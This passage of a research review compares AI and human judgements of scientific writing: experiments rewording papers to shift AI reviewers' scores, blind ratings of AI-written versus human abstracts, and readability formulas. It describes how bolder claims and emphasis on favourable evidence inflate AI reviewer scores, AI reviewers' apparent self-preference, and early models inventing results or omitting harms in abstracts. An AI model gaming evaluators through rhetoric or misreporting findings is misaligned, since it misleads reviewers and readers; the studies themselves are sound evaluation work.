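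The likely reason is that GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. If a reviewer gives every paper 6.5, its score will be 2.5 points above the human score for a paper that people gave a 4, but only half a point above for one they gave a 6. The gap will always be larger for whichever group has the weaker papers, even if the writing has no effect on the reviewer's scores. A weak paper therefore benefits from such a reviewer whether or not its author used AI.

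### Changing the wording while keeping the content

Comparing a paper with a reworded version of itself avoids this confounding, because both versions report the same research. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* with 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They took 20 from each of six ranges of human scores, so that the sample covered weak and strong work about equally. The originals and reworded versions total 4,200 manuscripts.

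In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 edited one aspect of each paper's presentation at a time. Each edit had a positive version, which made the presentation bolder or more elaborate, and a negative version, which did the reverse. Five AI reviewers from 2025 and 2026 then scored the edited papers on a 10-point scale. The table gives the average change from the original score.

| Aspect of presentation | Positive version | Negative version | Difference |
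|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claimed scope | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formality of the technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Scores depended most on how a paper presented its evidence, novelty and scope. Switching between the positive and negative versions changed the chance of a score of 6 or more by 13 percentage points for evidence, 12 for novelty and 9 for scope. The effects of novelty and scope came mostly from penalties on the cautious versions. Complex vocabulary and sentences made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that AI reviewers reward AI-written papers for elaborate vocabulary.

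AI editing did not raise scores by itself. Averaged over all the single-aspect rewrites, both positive and negative, scores changed by only 0.003 points under a standard reviewing prompt and 0.020 under a stricter one. If AI reviewers simply liked text that a model had reworded, both kinds of rewrite should have raised scores. The edit's effect on the paper's claims mattered much more than the fact that a model had made it.

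When the researchers combined all six positive changes, the versions edited by Opus 4.8 gained 0.38 points on average, while those edited by GPT-5.5 gained only 0.03. The stricter prompt, which instructed AI reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment, lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to wording.

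The effect also depended on the first score an AI reviewer had given. Emphasising the evidence raised the scores of papers first rated 1 to 3 by 1.05 points, but lowered the scores of those first rated 8 to 10 by 0.19. Li, Wang and colleagues note that this may partly be regression to the mean. An unusually low score is often partly due to chance, so a second score tends to be higher whatever the edit. Human ratings of the papers made no consistent difference to the effect, so stronger papers were not less affected by changes in wording.

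The main weakness of the experiment is that the editing models could revise captions, tables and the discussion of results, and the researchers did not require them to preserve the exact meaning of every sentence. A version that makes an important comparison easier to find may deserve a slightly higher score, which could explain some of the effect of emphasising evidence.

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, tested a narrower change by having Claude Opus 5 reword 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted and half rejected, in both a more confident and a more cautious style. The model had to keep the scope and evidence of each claim and change only how firmly the text expressed it. For example, a method that preserves a paper's content in the confident version seeks to do so in the cautious one.

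All six AI reviewers scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference, scoring the confident version higher for 40% of papers, the cautious version higher for 6%, and the rest equally. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, it would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 3% only in their cautious one. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the weakest preference, at 36% to 27%. The average score difference ranged from about 0.1 points for GPT-5.5 to 0.8 for the open model GLM-4.7. Nearly every reviewer showed the preference among both accepted and rejected papers, so it was not just leniency towards weak work.

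Most of this effect seems to come from reviewers penalizing caution. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging words, such as "may" and "likely", per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Few authors hedge that heavily, so the effect on ordinary papers is probably smaller.

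The AI reviewer had the methods and results to assess. If it relies on the authors' tone instead, it will reward overconfidence and penalise authors who describe their uncertainty honestly. One could argue, though, that a reviewer should doubt a claim that its authors hedge. The cautious versions also had the lowest agreement with the originals in an automatic check of factual consistency, scoring 0.895 on a scale up to 1, but this rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed the hedging and emphasising words.

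Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared two styles of correct English. One had the wider vocabulary and more varied phrasing that linguists associate with native speakers, and the other had features they associate with second-language writers. None of the six reviewers showed a significant preference. When the researchers told some of the reviewers to weigh style, they clearly preferred the native-like versions, so the test could have detected a preference.

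This result is some evidence against Laurito and colleagues' suggestion that models penalise human prose for traces of the author's background, at least for second-language English. It does not cover papers with grammatical errors, which the researchers deliberately left out. The result also agrees with the near-zero effect of complex vocabulary that Li, Wang and colleagues found.

Chance can affect a single paper's score more than wording does. When each of the six AI reviewers scored the same text repeatedly, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points for four of them, 0.85 for GLM-4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Averaging over many papers evens out this noise but not a consistent preference for confident wording.

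Some AI rewriting produces larger gains. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale across 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers and 24 experimental conditions. Every AI reviewer raised more scores than it lowered. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Davies and Gal, 2026) found that rewording the abstract alone can also raise an AI reviewer's score.

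In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, GPT models did the rewriting, and GPT reviewers tended to raise the rewrites' scores more than Claude did. The researchers see this as consistent with self-preference. But in the results of Li, Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5, reviewing under the standard prompt, raised the scores of Opus 4.8's combined rewrites by 0.09 points and left the scores of its own rewrites almost unchanged. GPT reviewers may therefore have raised scores more in the first experiment because their scores change more easily, rather than because they prefer GPT's text.

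Baumann and colleagues also consider the objection that rewritten papers deserve their higher scores because they are better. They agree that AI can make a manuscript more readable, but reply that the changes are purely textual and add no experiments. This answers the objection if scores are meant to measure only the science, but most conferences also ask reviewers to judge clarity, and the study does not measure how much clearer the papers became. There is a stronger reason to doubt the higher scores, which is that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores, compared with 0.49 with each other. A higher AI score is therefore weak evidence that human reviewers would think better of the paper.

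### Reconciling the experiments with the real reviews

The rewording experiments show that AI reviewers respond to how strongly a paper states its claims. This would favour AI-assisted papers as a group only if AI assistance usually makes the claims stronger. Sharma and colleagues did not measure how confidently the papers stated their claims, and authors use AI for many purposes, including grammar and translation. If most of these edits leave the strength of the claims unchanged, AI-assisted papers could gain little overall.

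The conference data would also miss a small effect. In the experiments, an AI reviewer acting alone scored two versions of the same paper, and many of the average changes were between 0.1 and 0.5 points. In the conference data, people decided the final scores and some AI-edited papers probably ended up in the human group, both of which would shrink any difference. A real advantage of 0.2 points could fall within the uncertainty of the estimates for accepted papers. The observational study is good evidence against large favouritism in human reviewing with AI help, but weaker evidence about small effects or fully automated reviewing.

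The AI-written papers in the simulated conference reported results that a model had predicted, an advantage that editing does not normally give real authors. In the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, emphasis on favourable evidence changed scores the most, and complex vocabulary hardly changed them. Favourable invented results are therefore a more plausible explanation for much of the 0.28-point gap than richer vocabulary. Researchers could test this by giving AI reviewers human-written and AI-written accounts of the same results.

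Something similar may have happened in Laurito and colleagues' experiment. An abstract consists largely of claims about evidence, novelty and scope, and GPT-4 may have stated these more strongly than the human authors or the other models did. That would explain why the models choosing between abstracts favoured GPT-4's so much more than the rest. This is a guess, because the later experiments used different models and scored whole papers. A direct test would have to compare the strength of the claims in each pair of abstracts.

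It is also unclear whether AI reviewers respond to wording more than people do. The three large rewording experiments have no human scores for the reworded papers, so they cannot measure AI–AI bias. Confident prose may impress human reviewers too, and people may be more biased than AI reviewers against second-language English. A 2020 experiment by Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali found preliminary evidence that academics rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native. Macharla Vasu and colleagues, who cite that experiment, found that the AI reviewers they tested made almost no such distinction.

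## What people prefer when they do not know who wrote the abstract

Some blind studies found that people rated AI-written abstracts far below human ones, others found that people rated the two about equally, and a few found that people preferred the AI-written versions. These differences matter because Laurito and colleagues measure AI–AI bias against a human preference rate of about 60%, which comes from only six readers. Most other blind studies collected ratings instead of asking readers to choose between two abstracts, so their results don't translate directly into a preference rate. They still help show whether that rate is likely to hold for other readers and newer models.

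### Early studies of medical and biological abstracts

The studies from 2023 and 2024 used models that are now obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. In *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, Cheng, Tsai and colleagues (2023) found a large preference for human-written abstracts, which averaged 8.09 out of 10, compared with 4.72 for AI-written ones. They removed the abstracts from ten papers each in *Nature*, *Genome Biology* and *Biological Psychiatry* and had ChatPDF, a tool based on GPT-3.5, write new ones. Eight experienced researchers read the full papers and then scored both abstracts from 0 to 10, using criteria such as whether each was precise, unbiased and comprehensive.

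The gap depended on the abstract's format, at 4.33 points for *Nature*, which uses a single block of text, and 2.33 for *Biological Psychiatry*, which uses four headed parts. Without headings, ChatPDF tended to focus on the introduction and conclusion. Even with headings, it wrote too little about results. Its *Genome Biology* abstracts had 66 words on results and 93 on conclusions, compared with 136 and 35 in the human-written ones. People who see only the abstract may not notice what is missing, as someone who has just read the paper will.

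Three of the 30 AI-written abstracts also stated wrong conclusions. In the same group's earlier study of psychiatry papers, 6 of 20 AI-written conclusions were wrong, yet experts rated the AI-written abstracts with headings about as highly as the originals. AI-written abstracts can therefore get a good average rating even when some of them are wrong.

Cheng and colleagues' experts were not told which abstracts were AI-written, but they got it right in 224 of 240 judgements (93%), so the comparison was hardly blind in practice. They were right every time for *Nature*, where the quality gap was largest, and 84% of the time for *Biological Psychiatry*, where it was smallest. The worst abstracts may have been the easiest to recognise, or the experts may have marked down the ones they recognised, but three formats are too few to tell which.

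In *Can ChatGPT assist authors with abstract writing in medical journals?*, Hwang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the full text of 62 recent randomised trials, most of them from leading journals, and asked for abstracts that followed each journal's guidelines. Five of the study's co-authors then compared the original abstract of each trial with the two generated ones, without knowing which was which. To measure readability, they picked the clearest of the three. To measure completeness, they scored each abstract on the 18 items of CONSORT for Abstracts, a reporting standard for randomised trials, and gave credit for an item only if it was accurate.

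| Measure | Original | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times picked as most readable (45 trials) | 14 | 28 | 3 |
| Average checklist score (out of 18) | 11.89 | 7.89 | 5.18 |
| Abstracts that properly reported the main result | 95% | 45% | 19% |
| Abstracts that properly reported harms | 66% | 15% | 13% |

The assessors chose GPT-3.5's abstracts as the most readable twice as often as the originals, although more than half of GPT-3.5's failed to report the trial's main result properly. Leaving out the figures probably made them easier to read, but they would have been less useful than the originals to a doctor deciding whether to use a treatment.

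Hwang and colleagues describe an apparent inverse relationship between readability and the checklist score. This holds for GPT-3.5 and the originals, but GPT-4's abstracts came last on both. Four of them described an unrelated study, and they contained an average of 1.13 false items each, compared with 0.03 for GPT-3.5. Laurito and colleagues' readers put the two models in the opposite order, so we can't judge how good a model's abstracts were from its name alone. GPT-4 may have done poorly in Hwang and colleagues' study because the version they used in ChatGPT in 2023 had trouble taking in a whole pasted paper, but this is a guess.

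The readability result is also weaker than it looks. It covers only 45 of the 62 trials, because the assessors did not finish the rest. The published comparison between GPT-3.5 and the originals (P = 0.003) treats the two counts as separate samples, although each vote could go to only one of them. Without the three votes for GPT-4, the split is 28 to 14, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

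The human abstracts also set a high standard, meeting 66% of the checklist on average, compared with averages of 33% to 54% in studies of a broader range of journals. GPT-3.5's abstracts met 44%, so they might have matched those in an ordinary medical journal.

### Abstracts of invented studies

In two other studies, the models had no paper to summarise, so they made up the research. Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues ran the experiment in *Evaluating science* (2024) during the reviewing for a 2023 conference on judgement and decision-making. GPT-3.5 wrote 20 abstracts, each from little more than the name of a subfield. The 217 participating reviewers each agreed to assess four abstracts instead of three. They knew that one of the four was AI-written, but not which one. They rated the quality of the research, including its design and analysis, from 0 to 10. GPT-4 later answered the same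 questions.

The real studies averaged 6.88 and the invented ones 4.01. This gap came almost entirely from the human reviewers, who rated the real studies 2.79 points higher in a regression. GPT-4 rated them only 0.12 points higher, which was not significant. The human reviewers were also much better at recognising the AI-written abstracts. The results barely changed when the researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o, a newer model.

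GPT-4 rated the invented studies no higher than the real ones, so the data don't support the claim in Shcherbiak and colleagues' discussion that AI evaluation significantly favoured its own output. GPT-4 did rate the invented studies about 2.7 points higher than people did. That is a very large AI–AI bias if human judgement is the standard, but it may have nothing to do with prose, because GPT-4, like GPT-4o in Sharma and colleagues' test, tended to give high scores to everything, including weak research.

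The experiment is also weak evidence about people's taste in writing. An invented study deserves a low score for research quality, however well the abstract reads. The reviewers had volunteered to assess an AI-written abstract, and may have marked down whichever one they suspected was AI-written. They often disagreed, with a correlation of only 0.38 between two reviewers' quality scores for the same abstract.

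By contrast, readers scored the writing in AI abstracts higher than in published ones in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Scientific Writing* (Zhilisbayeva, Shokrpour and Parvizi, 2026). In May 2024, the researchers gave GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 only the titles of 23 published medical papers. Three reviewers with experience in scientific writing then scored the AI-written and published abstracts from 0 to 2 on six criteria, without knowing the source. For clarity, coherence, structure and language, the median score was 2 for both models and 1 for the published abstracts.

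The difference in clarity was particularly large, with a Cliff's delta of 0.83 for GPT-4. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random AI score is higher than a random human score, minus the chance that it is lower. Zero means no difference, and 1 means the AI score is always higher.

The three sources scored about equally on accuracy, but the reviewers applied different standards. A human abstract had to match the findings of the published paper, while an AI-written one only had to be plausible and consistent with itself. A model given only the title has to invent the results, so its abstract could earn full marks for accuracy while reporting findings that were not in the study. Zhilisbayeva and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

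The two studies used different models and fields, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, abstracts of invented research could beat published ones on prose and lose badly on research quality. This suggests that we can't tell whether a preference for an AI-written abstract is sensible without knowing what readers were judging.

### Peer reviewers and AI-edited abstracts

AI-edited abstracts provide a better test of wording. In *The great AI witch hunt*, Hadan, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked 17 reviewers from leading human–computer interaction conferences to rate three versions of the same abstracts. The originals were highly cited abstracts from before ChatGPT. Google's Gemini paraphrased each one, then used the paper's introduction and conclusion to improve the paraphrase, producing the third version. The researchers call the third version AI-generated, but it began as a human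 abstract, so it falls somewhere between AI-edited and AI-written.

Each reviewer saw all three versions of two abstracts, one from a familiar area and one from an unfamiliar area, and rated them from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings, with the P value for any difference between the three versions.

| Rating | Original | Paraphrased | AI-generated | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.35 | 3.68 | 3.29 | 0.29 |
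| Reliability | 3.50 | 3.65 | 3.32 | 0.40 |
| Honesty | 3.35 | 3.82 | 3.38 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | 3.47 | 3.74 | 3.56 | 0.84 |
| Compellingness | 3.30 | 3.52 | 3.45 | 0.66 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. However, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-authored abstracts ‘more authentic’ than human-written ones* (2024), reviewers rated the paraphrased abstracts "far more highly" than the originals. In the article, the human abstracts scored slightly higher for honesty than the AI-generated ones (3.38 to 3.32), but in the paper, the AI-generated abstracts scored slightly higher (3.38 to 3.35).

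Part of the confusion comes from the paper's introduction, where Hadan and colleagues write that all reviewers perceived the paraphrased abstracts as more honest. They base this claim on a regression that adjusted for the reviewers' expertise, reviewing experience and use of AI. The odds of a higher honesty rating were 2.9 times as great for a paraphrased abstract as for an original (95% interval 1.1 to 7.2). But they compared two AI versions with the originals on five ratings, and with that many comparisons one significant result could easily be due to chance.

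Hadan and colleagues' data are compatible with either a moderate preference for AI-edited abstracts or no preference. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a large effect, so a study of 17 reviewers could easily have missed a modest one. The paraphrased version ranked first on all five ratings, but this is weaker evidence of a preference than it seems, because reviewers who liked an abstract tended to rate it highly on everything.

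The reviewers also guessed how much AI had contributed to each version, from 0 (entirely human) to 10 (entirely AI). The median guess was 2 for Gemini's paraphrases and 5 for both the original and the AI-generated abstracts.

### Urologists and the models of 2026

The best evidence on recent models comes from a urology paper, *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026), which used 15 studies published in 2025 or 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote an abstract for every study from its text, without seeing the published abstract. Eight urologists each rated all 60 abstracts, including the published ones, so every source received 120 ratings and had the same mix of strict and lenient raters.

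The urologists rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that an abstract was clearly written and of good quality, and then that it was useful and credible. They also said whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. The last column of the table leaves out the 3% of answers in which they were unsure.

| Source | Quality | Credibility | Judged to be human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 3.52 | 3.39 | 62% |
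| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.50 | 3.35 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.48 | 3.42 | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.21 | 3.28 | 43% |

Only GPT-5.5's quality rating differed significantly from that of the human abstracts (P = 0.046). Hack and colleagues suggest that its abstracts contained too many numbers. They averaged 66 each, compared with 30 in the human abstracts and about 35 in those by Claude and Gemini. Hwang and colleagues' assessors preferred GPT-3.5's abstracts, which left numbers out, so readers in both studies seem to have liked abstracts with fewer numbers. GPT-5.5 might have scored well on a checklist like the one in the earlier study because of the same numbers that the urologists seem to have disliked.

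These ratings can be roughly compared with the 61% preference rate for GPT-4's abstracts in Laurito and colleagues' experiment. Suppose that ratings vary randomly around each source's average with a standard deviation of σ, and that the AI text leads by *d* points on average. If readers choose whichever text they would rate higher, the preference rate is

*r* = Φ(*d* / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is about one point (an assumption, but a reasonable one for a five-point scale), a preference rate of 61% requires a lead of about 0.4 points. Claude and Gemini instead trailed the human authors by 0.04 and 0.02 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.25 points either way. A preference as strong as 61% would therefore probably have shown up, although one of 55% could have gone unnoticed.

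The four versions of each study's abstract appeared at different points in the survey, so the comparison was less sensitive than a side-by-side choice. Even so, the urologists' ratings are evidence against the idea that expert readers generally prefer AI-written abstracts, particularly because the models were much newer than GPT-4.

#### Agreement between the urologists

The urologists hardly agreed about which abstracts were good. The reliability of their combined quality ratings was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means that another panel of eight would give the same ratings. From this we can work out the reliability of a single reader. If *R* is the reliability of an average over *k* readers, the figure for one reader is

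*ρ* = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*) = 0.25 / (8 − 7 × 0.25) = 0.04

One urologist's opinion of an abstract therefore barely predicted another's. By the same formula, it would take about 96 urologists to rate the individual abstracts with a reliability of 0.8. Agreement on credibility was even lower, with a combined reliability of 0.06, not significantly different from zero.

Comparing average ratings between sources requires far fewer readers, because errors in rating individual abstracts partly cancel out. But the low agreement makes the equal averages harder to interpret, because the urologists may have seen little difference between human and AI writing, or some may have preferred one and some the other. Low agreement also makes it difficult to treat readers' opinions of an abstract as a fixed standard for judging a model.

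#### How well the urologists identified the source

The urologists correctly identified 49% of the AI-written abstracts and 62% of the human ones. With equal numbers of each, they would be right about 56% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. They called Claude's abstracts human almost as often as they did the human-written ones. Being confident didn't make a urologist more likely to be right, and the eight urologists agreed about which abstracts were AI-written no more often than chance.

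Cheng and colleagues' experts nearly always knew which abstract was which, so their opinions about AI could have affected their scores. The urologists mostly could not tell, so their ratings are closer to a blind comparison. GPT-5.5 may be an exception, because the urologists rated its abstracts lowest and also identified them as AI-written most often.

The study has other limitations. Seven of the eight urologists were still in training, and all eight read the abstracts in the same order. Because the human-written abstracts were recent, their authors may have used AI to edit them. Those abstracts ranged from 135 to 572 words and the AI-written ones from 241 to 377, so length could have influenced both the ratings and the guesses.

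Two other medical studies also provide no evidence that doctors prefer AI-written abstracts. Hack and colleagues report that in a similar experiment in otolaryngology, with 20 clinicians and four models, the human abstracts scored modestly higher. They also cite *Performance of artificial intelligence-generated vs human-authored abstracts in a real-world setting* (Kresoja, Schöber and colleagues, 2025), which found no significant difference between blind ratings of AI-written and human abstracts at a large cardiology congress.

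### How expertise can divide readers

None of these studies compared large groups of experts and non-experts reading the same abstracts, but an experiment with literary writing did something similar. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, October 2025), trained writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 people from graduate writing programmes and 516 general readers with a college education chose between human and AI passages without knowing the source.

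Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which need converting before we can compare them with the preference rates for abstracts. Their ratio divides the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds that the reader picks the human one. If *p* is the preference rate, this makes the ratio

OR = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

For writing quality, the ratio was 0.13 among the trained writers and 1.82 among the general readers, which means the trained writers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. Two studies that each recruited only one of these groups would have reached opposite conclusions.

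The trained writers also agreed with each other much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on writing quality was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. The trained writers seem to have shared a standard that the general readers lacked. Part of it may have come from their training, since the same group had written the human passages, although none of them judged their own.

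After the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages for quality, the trained writers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. Ordinary AI passages contained more clichés and other signs of machine writing, which the trained writers disliked and the extra training largely removed. The trained writers' earlier preference for human writing was therefore at least partly a dislike of a particular AI style.

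Fiction is only an analogy for abstracts, because a reader can reasonably judge fiction by its voice, but an abstract also has to report accurately what a study found. The experts also differed, since the trained writers had studied prose, whereas urologists know urology and may have no special interest in style. This could be why the urologists agreed so little about quality.

In Hadan and colleagues' data, reviewers who knew more about a topic tended to find all three versions of the abstracts clearer and more honest. The study had too few reviewers to establish whether expertise changes the preference between human and AI text.

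### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "better". The table below is ordered from the rows closest to a judgement of the writing to those closest to a judgement of the research.

| What readers judged | Study | AI-written abstracts compared with human ones |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and language | Zhilisbayeva and colleagues | Much better |
| Ease of reading | Hwang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 better, GPT-4 worse |
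| Clear writing and good quality | Hack and colleagues | About equal, except GPT-5.5 (worse) |
| Usefulness and credibility | Hack and colleagues | No significant difference |
| Complete and accurate reporting | Hwang and colleagues | Worse |
| Overall quality, after reading the paper | Cheng and colleagues | Much worse |
| Quality of the research | Shcherbiak and colleagues | Much worse |

AI-written abstracts generally did best when readers judged the prose and worst when they judged the content. The studies also differed in how much readers knew about the papers. Cheng and colleagues' experts had read the full papers and could see what an abstract got wrong, but the urologists rated credibility from the abstracts. People searching the literature are usually in the urologists' position, so a misleading abstract may do well when people rely on it most.

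The poor results in the last three rows of the table all come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, and in one case the model had no real study to report, so they do not show a permanent weakness of AI writing. Newer models may make fewer errors and leave out less. GPT-5.5 included plenty of figures, but the number of figures in an abstract does not show whether they are the right ones. A good test would be for experts to compare abstracts by current models with the full papers, as Cheng and colleagues did.

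AI-edited abstracts are a separate case, as Akpinar and colleagues also found. In Hadan and colleagues' study, Gemini's paraphrases scored slightly higher than the originals, but the more heavily rewritten version lost most of this advantage. Whether an abstract is publishable is a different question, and the editing trial by Hazra and colleagues is the closest test of it.

The clearest preference for AI wording in a forced choice comes from paper titles, where raters have little else to judge. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters compared human and AI-generated titles for 50 papers from leading medical journals. They chose the AI-generated title 61.8% of the time, close to the 61% for GPT-4's abstracts. This makes 61% more believable as a measure of how much people like AI wording, but an abstract can also omit a trial's side effects or most of its results, which a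 title isn't expected to include.

Sixteen raters preferred the AI-generated titles and five preferred the human ones. The human baseline for abstracts had six raters. If we drew six of the title raters at random, there would be about an 11% chance that at least half preferred the human titles.

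## Whether perceived readability explains the human preference

Readers may prefer AI-written abstracts because they find them easier to read. In the editing trial by Hazra and colleagues, people who did not know the source of an abstract rated GPT-4o's abstracts as more readable than the published ones. They were also more confident that reviewers would accept their edited versions. But when researchers applied readability formulas to another set of abstracts in 2026, the AI-written ones scored as harder to read, so if readers do find them easier, short words are probably not the reason.

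Readability can explain the preference only if readers find AI-written abstracts easier to read and like them more for that reason. The evidence for the first condition is reasonable, but most of the evidence for the second comes from experiments on human-written text.

### How ease can pass for quality

*Fluency, prediction and motivation* (2024) defines processing fluency as the felt ease or effort of mental work such as perceiving, recalling or deciding. *Conceptual fluency in inductive reasoning* distinguishes between how easily people actually process something, how easy it feels to them and what they then conclude. An effect at one stage may not reach the next. In that study, some participants processed the material more fluently than others, but their judgements did not differ significantly.

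Clear sentences might let people read an abstract faster, which feels easy, and readers might take that feeling as a sign that the abstract is good. This is partly reasonable, because clarity is part of good writing. It becomes a mistake when readers think better of the research because the prose is easy to read. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (2024) compares the feeling to leaving an exam that seemed easy and expecting a good mark. Students are right often enough to keep trusting the feeling, but not always.

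Ease of processing can also affect what people believe. People rate statements they have seen or heard before as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory implications* (2025) says this happens partly because repeated statements are easier to process. A competing theory, which doesn't require a feeling of ease, is that people believe any idea by default and reject it only afterwards.

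In Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), most undergraduates admitted to using more complex words to seem intelligent, but across three experiments, readers judged the writers of more complex texts to be less intelligent. For one experiment, according to Business Insider's *Science says using big words to sound sophisticated*, the researchers simplified the abstract of a sociology dissertation by replacing every word of nine or more letters with the second-shortest alternative in Microsoft Word's thesaurus.

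*Better Writing in Scientific Publications Builds Reader Confidence and Understanding* (Ryba, Doubleday and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment with 170 Australian science students. For each of three topics, the researchers wrote four versions of an abstract with the same content, ranging from an engaging style to a dense, traditional one. Students rated how easy each abstract was to read and how confident they were that they had understood it, then answered multiple-choice questions about it. The table gives the average ratings, rescaled to 0–100, and the share of correct answers.

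| Version | Ease | Confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 66 | 62 | 58% |
| Easy | 59 | 58 | 39% |
| Hard | 52 | 55 | 41% |
| Hardest | 44 | 49 | 48% |

Ease and confidence rose at every step, but understanding did not. Students who read the hardest version answered more questions correctly than those who read either of the middle two. Ryba and colleagues report a significant overall effect on understanding (P = 0.027), but it depends on the easiest version. They asked only two questions per abstract, which measures understanding much more crudely than a full test would. Still, the results suggest that an easier style can make readers feel they have understood more even when they have not.

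The experiment shows that style affects readers' confidence, but not that ease of reading causes the effect. The easiest version was less than half as long as the hardest (110 words versus 230) and contained no hedging words such as "potentially". Readers may have felt more confident because the text sounded more certain.

*Fluency, prediction and motivation* argues that people's expectations and goals change how fluency affects their aesthetic judgements. If the same applies to abstracts, easy prose may matter more to a student who wants the main point than to a reviewer who is looking for flaws in the method.

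### What readability formulas measure

Readability formulas estimate difficulty from features that a computer can count. One of the best known is Flesch Reading Ease:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. Take an abstract of 200 words with 8 sentences and 380 syllables. It has 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word, so its score is

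206.835 − (1.015 × 25) − (84.6 × 1.9) = 206.835 − 25.375 − 160.74 ≈ 20.7

This score is low on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, but abstracts contain many long technical terms. Dividing the same text into 10 sentences would raise the score by about 5 points. Removing 12 of the 380 syllables would have the same effect, so small differences in vocabulary can change the score noticeably.

The related Flesch–Kincaid formula converts the same two features into a US school grade:

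Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The example abstract has a readability grade of 16.6, which is university level. Ehara (2026) explains in *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* that the developers of readability formulas got the numbers in them by fitting the formulas to data on how well people understood different texts, rather than from a theory of reading.

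### Computed readability of AI-written abstracts

*Comparative analysis of text readability and writing styles* (Zou, Kuek and colleagues, 2026) applied nine readability measures to 150 published abstracts from ten journals in linguistics and computer science, and to 150 AI-written ones. The researchers gave Kimi 2.0, a Chinese chatbot, each paper without its abstract and had it write a new one of up to 300 words. The medians for five of the measures follow. Higher scores mean harder text, except on Flesch Reading Ease.

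| Measure | What it counts | Human | Kimi | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | Sentence length, syllables | 17.0 | 11.5 | <0.001 |
| Flesch–Kincaid | Sentence length, syllables | 16.8 | 17.6 | 0.029 |
| Coleman–Liau | Sentence length, letters | 17.0 | 18.4 | <0.001 |
| FORCAST | One-syllable words | 12.9 | 13.4 | <0.001 |
| Gunning Fog | Sentence length, words of three or more syllables | 20.2 | 20.8 | 0.306 |

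Six of the nine measures scored Kimi's abstracts as significantly harder, and the other three showed no significant difference.

Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to longer sentences as well as longer words, but judging by their medians, it seems to come almost entirely from the words. Both Flesch formulas use words per sentence and syllables per word, with different weights, so we can solve for both features from the median scores. This gives about 23.9 words per sentence and 1.96 syllables per word for the human abstracts, and 24.0 and 2.02 for Kimi's. The difference in syllables accounts for about 5.4 of the 5.5 points between the two Flesch Reading Ease scores. The estimate is rough because the medians for the two formulas may come from different abstracts. However, Kimi's abstracts also score as harder on FORCAST, which ignores sentence length.

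The gap of 0.8 Flesch–Kincaid grades amounts to only about 13 extra syllables in a 200-word abstract. Ehara calculates that, with sentence length held constant, one grade corresponds to words that are about 15% less common. On that basis, Kimi's words were about 12% less common. Other features of the text could easily outweigh a difference of this size.

Three experts in scientific writing compared the abstracts for the study and found Kimi's easier to read, with shorter, simpler sentences, but less precise. The readability formulas rated Kimi's abstracts harder to read, although Zou and colleagues describe the experts' opinions as consistent with the scores. The study's methods section doesn't mention hiding the source of the abstracts from the experts, so their expectations about AI writing may have influenced them.

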